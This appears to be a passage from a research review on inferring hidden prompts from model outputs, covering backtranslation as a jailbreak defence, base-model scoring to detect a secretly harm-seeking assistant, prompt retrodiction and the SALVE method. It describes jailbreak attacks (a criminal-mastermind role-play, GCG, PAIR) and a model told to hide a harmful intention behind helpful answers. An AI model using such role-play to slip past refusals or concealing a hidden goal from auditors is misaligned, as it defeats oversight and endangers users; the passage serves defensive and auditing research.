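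In one example, the user tells GPT-3.5 to play a criminal mastermind planning the heist of the century, and GPT-3.5 complies. The other model guesses from this reply that the request was "Steal from a high-value target", a request that GPT-3.5 refuses.

The test used 50 harmful requests. Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with little safety training, resisted 8% of jailbreaks made with the GCG search when undefended and 98% with backtranslation. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the rate rose from 8% to 94%, but it was only 56% when PAIR could try its prompts on the defended system. The scoring was lenient, because a defence counted as successful unless GPT-4 gave the reply the maximum harmfulness rating of 10.

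A wrong guess can make an innocent request look harmful. To prevent this, the system calculates how probable the original reply is given the guessed request. It ignores the guess if the average log-probability is below −2 nats per token, a probability of about 14% per token. The defence lowered the average quality rating of Vicuna's replies to ordinary requests from 6.80 out of 10 to 6.11 without this check and to 6.34 with it.

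The defence roughly doubled the time per ordinary request, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second reply after 20 tokens, usually enough to recognise a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that the method may fail if the reply is in a cipher, or if the target model was not trained to refuse harmful requests.

A later comparison, *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to backtranslation. It tested the method on eight open models and five datasets using F1, which combines the share of harmful requests that a method catches with the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful. Backtranslation averaged between 45.7 and 78.5, depending on the model, while asking the same model whether the request was harmful scored between 82.9 and 86.7. However, four of the five datasets test for harmful content in general, whereas backtranslation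 is meant to counter jailbreaks.

Researchers still use backtranslation as a baseline, for example in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026). But no later filter appears to use a backward-trained model. The direct evidence that backward training helps a safety filter therefore comes from one study with 83 harmful questions and 97 safe ones.

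### Hidden intentions in harmless answers

The filters work only if the reply reveals the request. Finding a hidden instruction when every reply looks harmless is harder. Amram (2026) does this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* by comparing how well different descriptions of the assistant predict its answers.

Amram gave Olmo 3, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, a system prompt saying that it had "a secret desire to inflict harm upon the user". The prompt also said that this situation offered no opportunity to do so, so the model should act helpful, harmless and honest. Olmo 3 then gave four answers to each of 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change from a cashier. Amram removed answers with suspicious words and had a language model remove any that seemed harmful or odd, which left 1,035 of the 1,200.

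The detector is Olmo's base model, the version that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. It is an ordinary forward model. For each answer, Amram calculates

score = ln P(answer | question, description A) − ln P(answer | question, description B)

Description A might say that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user, and description B that it simply responds to messages. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the score is the log odds in favour of A. The method can therefore infer a hidden prompt from the output it produced, without a backward model.

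A single answer provides little evidence. In one dilemma, a member of a group has done very little work on a shared assignment. The secretly harmful model advised talking to that person privately, and a model with the hidden goal of becoming the user's closest friend advised talking to the team. With the harmful description as A and the friendly one as B, the answers scored 0.7 and −1.4 respectively. This means the base model assigned the first answer twice as much probability under the harmful description as under the friendly one, and the second answer four times as much under the friendly description as under the harmful one.

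Amram adds up the scores of 30 answers to different questions and evaluates the totals with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random set of answers from the secretly harmful model gets a higher total than a random set from the comparison model. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the harmful model's sets tend to get lower totals.

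The AUC against the same model with no special prompt was 0.62 for one answer, 0.80 for ten and 0.94 for thirty. This is about what we would expect from adding up weak but independent clues. If the scores follow a bell curve, summing thirty answers multiplies the average difference between the totals by 30 but their random spread by only √30, which would raise an AUC of 0.62 to about 0.95.

As a baseline, Amram showed GPT-4.1 and the Olmo chatbot the two possible system prompts and asked which had produced each answer. The table gives AUCs for 30 responses. The owl, train and eagle models had system prompts telling them to love owls, trains or eagles, respectively, and the number sequences were continuations of random numbers.

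| Comparison | Base model | Better of the two prompted classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt, text | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friend, text | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Owls or trains, text | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Secret harm or secret friend, numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The 0.48 in the first row is GPT-4.1's result, and the Olmo chatbot scored 0.36. GPT-4.1 was about 18 months old when Amram published the study, so a newer model might do better.

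In number sequences, the method could tell owl-lovers from train-lovers but failed to distinguish the two secret intentions. Perhaps an instruction to act normally leaves too little trace in a list of numbers.

### What the score detects

Several controls suggest that the results on text are not just an artefact. Correcting for answer length lowered the AUC for secret harm only from 0.94 to 0.93. Descriptions of animal-lovers barely separated the secretly harmful model from the unprompted one. The Qwen2.5 base model, from a different family, still achieved 0.82 on Olmo's answers, while the Qwen chatbot achieved only 0.61 even with the exact system prompts.

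The descriptions have to be specific. One that mentioned only "a hidden intention" separated the secretly harmful model from the unprompted one with an AUC of 0.95, but it also perfectly separated the owl-loving model, which had no hidden intention, from the unprompted one. Amram concludes that such a vague description mostly detects whether the model has a system prompt at all.

An auditor therefore has to guess the possible intentions beforehand. Given six candidate prompts and 30 answers, the base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. Amram had to leave out the most natural alternative, a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model assigns any chatbot's answers the highest probability under that description.

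The score also greatly overstates the evidence. For secret harm against no prompt, a total of 20 nats would imply odds of about 500 million to one if the base model's probabilities were accurate. Amram's correction multiplies the total by 0.19 and subtracts 2.13, which leaves 1.67 nats, or odds of about five to one. To calculate such a correction, an auditor needs answers from the audited model under each candidate prompt. Corrections calculated from other models or other pairs of descriptions were unreliable.

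A high score does not show that a model is dangerous. In situations where harm would have been easy, the secretly harmful model gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time, the same rate as the unprompted model. Amram also fine-tuned a new model on each one's answers. The base model distinguished the two new models with an AUC of 0.94, but the one trained on the secretly harmful model's answers was no more harmful than the other.

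The intentions also came from system prompts. Developers worry more about objectives that a model acquires in training, and Amram notes that these can be much harder to find.

A backward-trained model might help by suggesting descriptions that the auditor had not thought of. If the list of descriptions is fixed, the model would help only by estimating the probabilities more accurately, as with backward scoring. Nobody appears to have tested either use. To suggest useful descriptions, the model would probably have to read dozens of answers at once, because each contains little evidence.

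### Retrodicting a readable prompt

Some hidden influences on a model are not text. In activation steering, researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. A soft prompt is a series of vectors used in place of a written prompt and adjusted by training until the model behaves as desired. Looking up the real tokens nearest to these vectors rarely helps explain what the soft prompt does. According to *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the nearest tokens for a soft prompt that makes a model concise include "London" and the Korean for "became".

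On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous researcher porby proposes training a model to "retrodict" prompts, or infer them from the text that followed. Given text from a steered model, the trained model would write an ordinary prompt that could have produced the same text. People could then read the prompt to understand what the steering does.

Training could start with ordinary text, since any passage can serve as the output and the text before it as the prompt. One version would train the model to read a passage and write the text that came before it, in normal order. Another would train it to predict the preceding tokens in reverse order, as a backward model does.

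This would produce plausible prompts, but they might not have the same effect as the steering. porby therefore suggests a second stage that compares the target model's activations under the steering vector or soft prompt with its activations under the retrodicted prompt. Training would reduce the average squared difference between the two over the same output text.

porby points out several difficulties:

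- Choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step, so the training signal cannot pass back through it in the usual way. Reinforcement learning could get around this, but testing many alternative tokens is expensive.
- If one model both writes the prompts and provides the activations, the activations it is trying to match change as it trains.
- A retrodictor trained on one model's activations may not work for another model.
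- The prompts that match the activations best may not be readable, as with the gibberish from likelihood searches.

porby has not tested the idea, and doubts that an experiment small enough for a couple of consumer graphics cards would be interesting. It is also uncertain whether a suitable prompt always exists. porby's 2024 post *soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* asks how closely even a soft prompt can reproduce the effects of activation steering, and a written prompt is more restricted.

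### The closest experiment so far

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) is the nearest test of this aim, though it involves no backward-trained model. It studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model that prefers cats can start to prefer cats too.

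The SALVE method looks for the system prompt that best explains 10,000 such sequences. It first trains a soft prompt to make the sequences as probable as possible. It then turns the soft prompt into words by asking the model to state its system prompt. The answer is often generic, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that make the sequences most probable.

In theory, this search should find the original prompt. That prompt gives the lowest possible expected loss, because with it the model's predictions exactly match the process that generated the sequences. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt achieves this minimum.

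SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while the best earlier method did so in 7 and GCG in none. For the cat data, SALVE produced a prompt about an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers created the preference by activation steering, which is the case porby has in mind. The prompts that did name the animal were also less fluent. In about a third of the runs, the search found text naming the animal but chose a different prompt that fitted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt can express only part of what a change inside the model does, in which case a better search alone would not solve the problem.

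The words around a soft prompt may also matter. In *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, a soft prompt trained inside a short sentence beginning with "Please" made a model respond in Spanish. When asked what it had been told, the model output "Please respond in Spanish."

A backward model could give a search like SALVE's better starting points, as it did for BayesPrompt. But one trained only on ordinary text would probably be little use on number sequences. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts, it never named the animal in 20 runs. Like PTP's, a backward model would probably have to learn the target's behaviour from outputs the target produced under many known prompts. Even then, it might not recognise the effects of a steering vector that no prompt can reproduce.
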